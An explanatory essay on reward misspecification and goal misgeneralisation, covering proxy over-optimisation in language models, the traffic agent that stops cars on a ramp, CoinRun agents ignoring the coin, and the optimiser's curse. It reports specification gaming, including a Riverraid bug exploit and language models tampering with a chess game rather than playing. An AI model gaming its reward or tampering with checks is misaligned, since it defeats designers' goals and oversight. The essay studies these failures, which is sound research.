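$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

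If the true values and the noise have equal variance, an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. The optimiser gets less value than the proxy score indicates, but it still does better by choosing the higher score.

The true result falls only when the proxy is wrong in a more systematic way, typically at extremes its designers never checked. Gao and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to grade answers from cases in which longer answers were always better. It may keep giving longer answers higher grades well past the point where extra length makes them better.

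*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* examines when a proxy is completely safe, or "unhackable", meaning that a policy change that raises the proxy never lowers the true reward. If a program may choose any mixture of actions, a proxy can be unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant or if, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) put it in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, both rank all policies in the same order.

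A proxy can rank a few unmixed policies correctly and still misrank mixtures of them. Suppose policies A, B and C have true values of 0, 5 and 10, and proxy values of 0, 8 and 10. The proxy ranks all three correctly. But a program that plays C 70 per cent of the time and A otherwise has a true value of 7 and a proxy value of 7. Switching to B raises the proxy value to 8 and lowers the true value to 5. For a finite set of policies, there are always useful pairs of rewards that are unhackable, meaning that switching to a policy with a higher proxy value never lowers the true value.

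### Leaving something out of the objective

Many proxies fail because they omit something that people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about such proxies. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. A robot has a proxy utility that rises with some attributes but ignores at least one. Limited resources restrict the possible states $s$ to those where $C(s)\le 0$, and $C$ also rises with every attribute. Once the resources are used up, the robot can therefore improve one attribute only by reducing another. The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

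One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. The table works through this example from an invented starting point and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

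| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot raises true utility, because revenue and engagement were neglected and can be improved with little loss elsewhere. After the second row, each further gain does more harm than good. The last step raises the proxy by about 0.1 and lowers true utility by almost 2.

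The loss stops there only because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The theorem concerns what happens when an omitted attribute can fall a long way. It requires that for every level of utility $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \text{ and } U(s)\ge u\}$$

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can ensure this. Then for any $u$, however low, and any proxy that omits an attribute, the robot eventually pushes true utility down to $u$ or below, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, so this guarantee of harm holds only if the sets are compact.

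The proof starts from a state with the highest proxy value among all possible states whose true utility is at least $u$. Compactness ensures that such a state exists. From there, the robot can slightly reduce an attribute the proxy omits and use the freed resources to raise one it counts. The resulting state has a higher proxy value than any state with true utility of at least $u$, so a robot that maximizes the proxy must end up in a state with true utility below $u$.

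The theorem holds however the robot optimises and whichever attributes the designers choose, but it assumes that everything competes for the same resources and that the robot can keep going indefinitely. Many narrow systems don't fit these assumptions. For example, a thermostat's objective leaves out the furniture, but the thermostat cannot sacrifice the furniture for a steadier temperature.

### Pushing a proxy harder

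Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a program optimises a proxy. They studied language models that learn from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

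They did this in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To measure how far the optimised policy $\pi$ had moved from the original $\pi_0$, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and took its square root:

$$d=\sqrt{\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}}$$

Here $y$ runs over the possible answers. These formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

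$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Suppose that for best-of-$n$ sampling $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$. The true score is then 0.75 above its starting value at $d=1$, 1 above it at $d=2$, 0.75 above it at $d=3$, and back to its starting value at $d=4$. The peak at $d=2$ corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers.

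Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data made the proxies more robust. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one's.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested programs of different sizes on nine proxy rewards in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. More capable programs often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The true reward fell with five of the proxies, and with four of those, the program's behaviour changed suddenly as its network grew.

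In one traffic task, the program controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a proxy, high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Stopping can raise the average speed. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone drives at 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If it stays on the ramp and the others drive at 30, the average is 28.5, even though the waiting car never completes its journey.

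Most of these proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, even in the programs that exploited them, so a designer who checked only the correlation would have missed the problem. Still, four of the nine proxies caused no such fall. In Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and scored more points, although some programs exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start.

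The two studies had different results on whether more capable programs do more harm, but they tested different things. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, both already trained to imitate human answers. Pan and colleagues' larger networks could find ways of driving that the smaller ones never produced, which may explain the difference.

Both studies date from 2022, and Gao and colleagues used language models from the GPT-3 series. Researchers have since found similar patterns in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

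In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues added the amount of preference data to the picture. In their model, the most that optimisation can add to the true reward is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(pM)\}}.$$

$\sigma$ measures how much the answers vary in true quality, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, moving further from the original model cannot raise this limit, because the data contain too little information about which answers are better. Collecting enough extra comparisons to raise $pM$ from a thousand to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by only about 41 per cent.

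They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted, although $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy model. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of people, so neither experiment measured the further problem of errors in human judgement.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concerns the extreme case. According to a summary by Aouad and colleagues, an agent in that paper's model will probably cause a catastrophe if it optimises such an objective over a large enough range of outcomes. This result is about a mathematical model and does not show how close any present system is to that point.

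### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

A proxy can also do harm in a system that only makes predictions. American health systems use commercial algorithms to decide which patients should get extra help with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3 per cent of predicted costs automatically qualified for the extra help, and primary care doctors considered whether others in the top 45 per cent would benefit.

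The algorithm predicted costs well. At the same risk score, Black and White patients went on to have roughly the same costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the score where patients automatically qualified, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year, partly because they had less access to it. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore have underestimated how ill Black patients were.

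Obermeyer and colleagues measured the problem in three separate ways.

| Test | Measure | Using cost | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with the original scores | Black share of patients who automatically qualify | 17.7% | 46.5% |
| New algorithms trained by the researchers | Black share of the top 3 per cent | 14.1% | 26.7% |
| Manufacturer's national data | Extra chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score | 48,772 | 7,758 |

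In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. For the second test, they used the same data and method to train one algorithm to predict cost and another to predict active chronic conditions. For the third, they worked with the manufacturer, which had confirmed the bias among 3.7 million patients. Replacing cost with an index that combined health and cost removed 84 per cent of the excess.

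Cost was a defensible choice, since one purpose of the programme was to save money and sicker patients usually cost more. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it does not measure how much a patient would benefit from extra help. But the correction shows how much the choice of objective can matter, even when the data and training method stay the same.

### Are games the easy case?

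The boat's failure does little to undermine the results for chess and Go, because the rules of those games define winning. AlphaZero's reward was the result of the game, so nobody had to guess how to measure success. If OpenAI had rewarded the boat only for its finishing position, the objective would have matched the race, although a program can still learn a different goal from a correct reward.

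Success can be hard to reach by chance as well as hard to define. AlphaZero could learn from its earliest games because even a random game of Go ends with a winner. A boat that steers at random may never reach the finish, so designers have a reason to reward something easier to achieve.

Games are also easy because the usual programs can only choose legal moves. A chess engine cannot win by editing the board, so its objective does not need to forbid that. Language models with wider access to a computer, when told to win a chess game, have sometimes tampered with the game instead of playing it. For such a system, "win" is an incomplete objective unless it includes following the rules. The frozen plane in Riverraid is a smaller example, since the program exploited a software fault from within the game.

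### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising early. In the invented best-of-$n$ example, this means choosing among about 150 answers rather than millions. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy is still rising when the true result begins to fall. Someone has to check the true result periodically, and a sudden change like the one in the traffic task may happen between checks.

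Designers can also keep a program close to behaviour they already know. OpenAI suggested having the boat learn from human demonstrations, since nearly all people would try to finish the race. For language models, the usual method is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked much like early stopping and gave no better true score at a given divergence, though they warn that the result may depend on the training settings. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They also cite work from 2023 to 2025 in which more pessimistic scoring, or combining several reward models, reduced the harm.

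Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one. Each of their detectors worked well on some tasks but did little better than chance on at least one other. Unusual behaviour is not always bad, and a small change in behaviour can lead to a large loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend revising the objective as the world changes. In the recommendation example, the designers could reward revenue and engagement at first, then stop once all four attributes reach 5. They could also forbid the robot to change anything the proxy omits. Every gain in a suitably chosen proxy would then be a real gain, but the designers would need a way to protect attributes they may not have thought to list.

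A program can also treat its objective as uncertain. Suppose the boat's program assigns a 50% chance that its designers want points and a 50% chance that they want race wins. It divides each score in the table by 1,200, so that both objectives run from 0 to 1, then averages the two.

| Policy | Value if points matter | Value if winning matters | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the fastest line | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
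| Finish, with detours | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Circle in the lagoon | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

The program now takes the fastest line. Pan and colleagues suggest a similar approach, training a policy against a range of possible rewards. The approach works here because winning the race is on the list of possible rewards and has a high enough probability. If the program assigned a 90 per cent probability to its designers wanting points, it would go back to circling.

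## CoinRun: the right reward and a different learned goal

The boat program failed because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. In CoinRun, the reward was right, but the trained program still headed for something else. CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to collect a single coin at the right end. Touching any of the obstacles in between, some of which move, kills the character. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can have as many as they like. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* presents the game as a test of whether programs learn skills that work on new levels or only memorise old ones.

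### Moving the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained a program for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right. They then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The program still avoided obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident and often went past it to the end of the level.

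The 2022 version of the paper calls this goal misgeneralisation. The program remains competent in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones was a failure of skill, because KataGo misjudged which groups would survive. The CoinRun program was skilled enough to reach the coin but went to the wall instead.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their program on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The program collected the coin in 59.1 per cent of them, while a baseline that picked at random among three rightward moves collected it in 55.5 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues think better avoidance of obstacles could explain the whole difference. In one level, their trained program kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain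 view behind it.

Koch and colleagues found the same kind of failure in mazes. A program trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another program earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the program went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

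### How much variety is enough

Koch and colleagues also trained programs with the coin in a random place 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of the time. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the program ignored it in the test. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) presented the same results in a forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. A reader there pointed out that moving the coin even 2 per cent of the time cut this failure to about a third, but that programs with more varied training died or got stuck more often. Perhaps these programs had learned that going right was not enough before they had learned to do anything harder.

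Two per cent of the levels is still a large number. If no level lasted more than 1,000 steps, as in Armstrong and colleagues' version, the program played at least 200,000 levels in training, and at least 4,000 of them had a randomly placed coin. The training levels don't have to include every coin position either. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a program trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected them anywhere in the level.

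Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal without giving any reward in the new levels. Their company's proprietary method, ACE, compared images from 50 of the new levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two guesses at the true reward: getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A program that maximised the average of the two collected the coin in 65.4 per cent of levels. When a person picked the correct guess and the program trained on that, it reached 71.7 per cent. These results are only from CoinRun, where there were just two plausible guesses and a person could choose between them from a picture of each.

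### Why a correct reward leaves the goal open

During training, the reward affects the program only through the scores of the policies it tries. When the coin is always at the far right, "go to the coin" and "go to the far right" earn the same reward in every level. The reward therefore doesn't favour either policy, and the result depends on which the network learns more easily. Moving right doesn't require the network to recognise a coin. Koch and colleagues suggest that a network is more likely to learn a stand-in goal if it is simpler than the true one, gives more frequent signs of progress, or is easier to predict.

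A program's preference can be arbitrary. Koch and colleagues trained a program to reach a yellow gem, then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* studied more than 1,000 programs in a simpler maze and found that the programs detected the object through one particular colour channel of the image. Changing only the random seed used in training could change what a program preferred.

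Nothing in the training levels showed that the coin mattered and the wall did not, so it may seem unfair to call any of this a mistake. Koch and colleagues accept the point, but say this is what makes the problem hard. The designers know which goal they meant, but that information is not in the program's training data.

A few informative levels may not be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a theorem about levels in which the true goal and a stand-in call for different behaviour. Suppose that such levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and that the return in each level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the stand-in can lose at most 1 in these levels and loses nothing in the others, so

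$$\text{average loss in training}\le \alpha\times 1+(1-\alpha)\times 0=\alpha.$$

Real training stops at some distance $\varepsilon$ from the best possible result. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it can stop at this policy. Suppose these levels make up a share $\beta$ after training, and the policy loses more than $C$ in each. Its average loss is then more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.5$, the flaw causes an average loss of at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 in use. The theorem shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, 2 per cent was enough to make a large difference.

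Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing how training chooses its levels. A second program looks for levels where the first has the highest regret, and training aims for

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}\,G(\pi,\theta),$$

where $G(\pi,\theta)$ is the regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. If the policy can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret everywhere, so the minimum is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, however rare. If a program ignores the cheese, the level-chooser can raise its regret by moving the cheese.

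This guarantee covers only levels the designers can generate, and it requires the reward to be correct in all of them. In experiments with simple grid mazes, ordinary training on random levels produced goal misgeneralisation. The regret-based methods produced it less often but did not always prevent it.

### A written objective and a learned one

Böck's Connect Four solver has its objective in its code, where anyone can read it, as the labels +1, 0 and −1 for finished games. If a programmer swapped the labels for wins and losses and ran the calculation again, the solver would play perfectly to lose. Only part of Stockfish's objective is set this way. Its search takes the results of finished games from the rules, but its evaluation network learned from ordinary chess, so swapping those results would change its play mainly near the end of a game.

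The CoinRun program contains no such line of code. Its network takes screen pixels as input and outputs a move. The reward served only to adjust the network's weights during training, so researchers have to infer any goal from what the program does or what happens inside the network.

Koch and colleagues tested a program that has an "actor", which chooses moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. In 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, but the actor walked through it all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimates fit a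 goal of being at the wall, while the actor's moves fit a goal of going right, so it is hard to name one goal for the whole program.

They also used a calculation that compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ through a grid. One is that the path came from something heading for a particular square. The other is that it came from a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front. If the two are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

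$$P(\text{goal}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{goal}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{goal}}(\tau)+p_{\text{rule}}(\tau)}.$$

This probability was 0.9999 for paths that led to the target's former location, as high as for paths to the real target, and 0.07 for mostly random paths. The calculation can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill, but the researchers generated these paths themselves to imitate each case. They acknowledge that the method needs a sensible list of possible goals and soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

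### Does a chess program try to win?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can treat a system as having a goal when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, a view he called the intentional stance. Koch and colleagues adopt this view and add that the goal must not merely restate the program's policy. By this standard, Stockfish tries to win. A person who can't predict its next move can still predict that it will beat them, even from a position neither side has seen before, and they couldn't predict as much from any list of its habits they could write down.

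The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that this description applies only to legal chess moves. After training, a chess program receives no reward for winning. It does not object when the opponent makes an illegal move, bait weaker players into mistakes, or look for more games to win. The post's main argument is that many utility functions look like "trying to win" on the board, but only a few would still look like it in the wider world, and training on chess has no way to select those few.

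For example, one utility function might give 1 for a win by legal moves, and another might give 1 whenever the computer's record shows a win. A program that can only make legal moves would play the same way under either. Its behavior would differ only if it could edit the record, so we can't tell from its games which function describes it better. The CoinRun levels had the same problem while the coin was next to the wall.

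One reply came from an employee of MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, who had worked on *The Problem*, the essay that the post criticises. The commenter says the essay used chess to answer two common objections, that machines will never be better than people at cognitive tasks and that they will never pursue a goal robustly over a long time. In the commenter's view, chess programs do pursue a goal, and they are safe because they can do so little. The post's author answers that a program has a goal only if a simple utility function describes everything it does. Many actions in the real world would help a chess program win, the author argues, but it takes none of them, "not for a lack of intelligence".

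Some of the examples are weak. A chess program has no way to look for another game, so its failure to do so is not evidence about its goal. The point about baiting weaker players is better, because a program could do that with legal moves. Plain minimax scores two drawn lines equally, even if a weak opponent would probably go wrong in one of them. So "it maximises the result against the best replies" predicts its choice better than "it tries to win", which is only an approximation even within chess.

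Other critics say that training produces a collection of habits that each did well in certain situations, rather than a goal. The CoinRun actor fits this account well, since it kept going right even where its own critic estimated less reward. One could also say that its goal was to go right, but such a simple goal is hard to tell from a habit. KataGo's trouble with rings fits both accounts, since it may have been trying to win with a false estimate, or it may never have learned the right response.

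The two accounts lead to different predictions about new situations. A program with a goal should find another way to reach it when the old way stops working, while a program with only habits should repeat what worked before. Chess programs pass this test in most positions, so it seems reasonable to say they try to win, as long as the claim is only about choosing legal moves. A claim about what they would do with more options needs a test like moving the coin.

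### Looking ahead inside the network

A network that played only from habit would not need to represent its own future moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such representations in Leela's network. They ran the network without the search program that normally surrounds it, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network. Even without that program, the network is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

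The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. In every layer, the network has a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could change the values for a single square. They ran the network on a slightly altered puzzle with a different best move, then copied the values for one square from that run into a run on the original puzzle.

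In the middle layers, changing the square where the player's next move would land, such as h4, was enough on average to lower the probability of the correct first move from, say, 50 per cent to 13. Apart from the first move's own square and the altered one, the most sensitive square would have lowered it only to about 37 per cent.

The researchers also looked at how information moves between squares. One connection often carried information from the landing square of the later move to the landing square of the first. Setting that connection's value to zero, out of about 1.5 million such values, cut the probability from 50 per cent to 18 or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. They also blocked the connections that the network could use to work out what the piece would do after the later move. This had an effect at least as large in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tried. They then trained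 a simple probe to read the later move from the network's internal values. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

The probe alone would show only that the information is present in the network, while the interventions show that the network uses it to choose a move. But Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles that were likely to need looking ahead, and the effects were weaker in puzzles without an immediate recapture. They do not know the exact method the network uses, and they did not test whether it compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that it does consider several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly between positions.

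Looking ahead does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether the look-ahead had failed there or something else had overridden it. According to its subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead". If that is right, the network contains both habits and something like planning, and the habits sometimes override the planning.

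Researchers have found clearer plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get a box permanently stuck. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that keeps an internal state from one step to the next. That state contains a plan that predicts the network's moves about 50 steps ahead and influences them. The plan gets longer and better over the first few steps. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walks in circles, which gives it more time to compute, and the researchers show that training rewarded this.

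Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the network's method. Parts of its internal state record which way it will push a box if the box reaches a given square. The network builds paths by extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and it gives obstacles negative values. This procedure developed through trial and error during ordinary training, without anyone programming it.

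These studies are evidence against the view that trained game programs only have fixed responses to the current position, but they are much weaker evidence about which goal a program has. The Sokoban network plans towards the marked squares, but in training the boxes always had to go there, just as the coin was always next to the wall. A network could plan just as well to reach the wrong place. Planning also isn't necessary for good play, since a program that looks up its moves in Böck's table never loses a won game, and it does so without planning.

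## Why consistent pursuit beats random choice, and what coherence theorems add

Some of the programs so far beat random choice easily, some barely matched it, and the boat in the lagoon won no more races than a boat that steered at random. A little probability theory accounts for all of these results. It starts from the fact that the best of several options is worth at least as much as their average. If a program has $n$ legal moves with true values $V_1,\dots,V_n$, a random player earns the average, and

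$$\max_i V_i\ \ge\ \frac1n\sum_i V_i,$$

with equality only if all the moves are equally good. Choosing at random with unequal probabilities doesn't help either, since no weighted average exceeds its largest term. Matching pennies may look like an exception, because tossing the coin is the best way to play. But the opponent there responds to the player's whole policy, so the options to compare are policies, and tossing the coin is one of them.

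When dice or cards affect the result, the value of a move is its expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a philosophy textbook, argues that a decision rule should consider every outcome an act might bring about and weigh each in proportion to its probability. There is a more practical reason to use expected utility when a program plays many games. In the dice game with a quiet move worth 0 and a bold move worth 0.05, 10,000 bold moves earn 500 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 92, so the bold player will almost certainly finish ahead.

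A real program doesn't know the true values, so it chooses by a score. Suppose there are two moves whose values differ by $d$, and the program picks the better one with probability $p$. On average it earns

$$\text{the average of the two values}+\left(p-\tfrac12\right)d.$$

A program therefore beats a coin toss if it is right more than half the time. Being right matters most when $d$ is large, so it can misjudge many close decisions and still do well.

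### How much a score is worth

With more than two options, the answer depends on the correlation between scores and true values. This is a number $r$ between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two rise and fall together. Suppose that the options are independent of one another, that scores and true values are jointly normal, and that the true values have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. We can then split each true value into a part that the score predicts and a part that it doesn't:

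$$V_i=\mu+r\sigma Z_i+\varepsilon_i.$$

$Z_i$ is the score in standard units, meaning the score minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation. The remainder $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero and is independent of the score. The program picks the option with the highest $Z_i$. Because this choice depends only on the scores, the remainder still averages zero for the chosen option, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{chosen}}]=\mu+r\,\sigma\,m_n,\qquad m_n=\mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)].$$

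The gain over random choice is therefore $r\sigma m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. Its value is 0.56 for two options, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The table applies this formula to moves whose true values average 40 points with a standard deviation of 10.

| Correlation $r$ | Best of 2 by score | Best of 10 by score | Best of 100 by score |
|---|---|---|---|
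| 1 | 45.6 | 55.4 | 65.1 |
| 0.5 | 42.8 | 47.7 | 52.5 |
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| −0.3 | 38.3 | 35.4 | 32.5 |

The program follows its scores just as consistently in every row, but its results vary with the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, it gets half of the possible gain. With a correlation of zero, it does no better than chance, however many options it compares. With a correlation of −0.3, it does worse than chance, and comparing more options makes its results even worse.

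Both bad estimates and a wrong objective can lower $r$. Suppose the program estimates a proxy, and its errors are independent of both the proxy and the true value. Then

$$r=r_{\text{estimate}}\times r_{\text{objective}},$$

where $r_{\text{estimate}}$ is the correlation between the score and the proxy, and $r_{\text{objective}}$ is the correlation between the proxy and the true value. If these are 0.6 and 0.8, $r$ is 0.48. If the objective's correlation is −0.4 instead, better estimates do harm. Raising $r_{\text{estimate}}$ from 0.5 to 1 changes $r$ from −0.2 to −0.4, and the best of ten moves by score falls from 36.9 points to 33.8.

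The program also has to act on its scores. If it follows them a fraction $f$ of the time and otherwise chooses at random, its gain falls to $f r\sigma m_n$. If any of these factors is zero, the gain is zero, however large the others are.

To help with a choice, a scoring method's scores must correlate with results among the options in that choice. A chess evaluation function may correlate well with results across many positions because one side is a rook ahead in many of them, but that doesn't help it choose between two quiet moves that both keep the rook. The no-free-lunch theorem also implies that no scoring method has a positive correlation for every possible objective.

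### Why the winning option disappoints

An option with the highest score usually has a flattering error as well as a good true value. Decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. It occurs even if each score is right on average. Let $a$ be the option with the highest score and $b$ the one with the highest true value. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[S_a]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[S_b]=V_b\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[V_a].$$

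The scores $S$ vary from one attempt to the next, while the true values stay fixed. The first step holds because $a$ always has the top score, the second because $b$'s score is right on average, and the last because no option is worth more than $b$. So on average, the chosen option's score is at least as high as its true value, and usually higher.

In the example with ten moves, suppose that each score equals the move's true value plus an independent error whose standard deviation is also 10. The highest score averages 61.8 points, but the move with that score is worth only 50.9 on average. The program therefore overestimates its result by an average of 10.9 points, although its choice is still 10.9 points better on average than a random one.

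If all the scores are equally reliable, a program can correct for the curse by moving each score halfway back towards 40. This keeps the scores in the same order, so the program's choice stays the same. The correction can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one move scores 60 with an error whose standard deviation is 10, and another scores 55 with a standard deviation of 5. The best estimates are 50 for the first and 52 for the second, so the program should choose the second move, even though its original score was lower. AlphaZero's rule of playing the most visited move is a rough safeguard against choosing a move because of an unreliable high score.

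The curse also matters when a program compares its best option with a fixed alternative, as TD-Gammon had to when an opponent offered a double.

### When rare errors are very large

According to the formula, more search improves the result without limit, as long as $r$ is positive. This depends on the normal distribution, in which huge errors are extremely rare. If errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large ones are much more common, the highest score among many options may be almost useless as a guide to true value.

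Suppose a program's scores are perfect except for a fault that affects one move in a thousand, whatever the move's true value. The fault adds a random amount between 0 and 10,000 points. As long as none of the moves has the fault, the program picks the best one. Once one does, that move almost always wins the comparison, and it is worth only 40 points on average. The chance that $n$ moves are all free of the fault is $0.999^n$, so the result is roughly

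$$40+0.999^n\times 10\,m_n.$$

| Moves compared | Chance that none is faulty | True value of the chosen move | Value the normal formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 55.2 | 40.8 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 62.7 | 41.4 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 51.9 | 41.8 |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | about 40 | 42.1 |

The small search works very well, but the big one does no better than chance. This rise and fall in performance resembles the over-optimisation curves for language models. The normal formula instead predicts almost no gain from the small search and slightly more from the big one, because the overall correlation is only about 0.05. The correlation is so low because the few faulty scores vary so much. If the faulty moves were also worse than average, as circling in the lagoon was for winning the race, a big search would do worse than chance.

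An opponent can cause the same problem even if the program itself searches no further. The attackers that beat KataGo were in effect searching for positions where its evaluation had a large error, so a low error rate in ordinary games gave little protection.

### Going in circles for a fee

All of this assumes that each option has a single score. If a program's preferences go in circles, no such scores exist. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. A utility function for these preferences would need

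$$U(\text{apple})>U(\text{pear})>U(\text{quince})>U(\text{apple}),$$

which is impossible, because no number is greater than itself.

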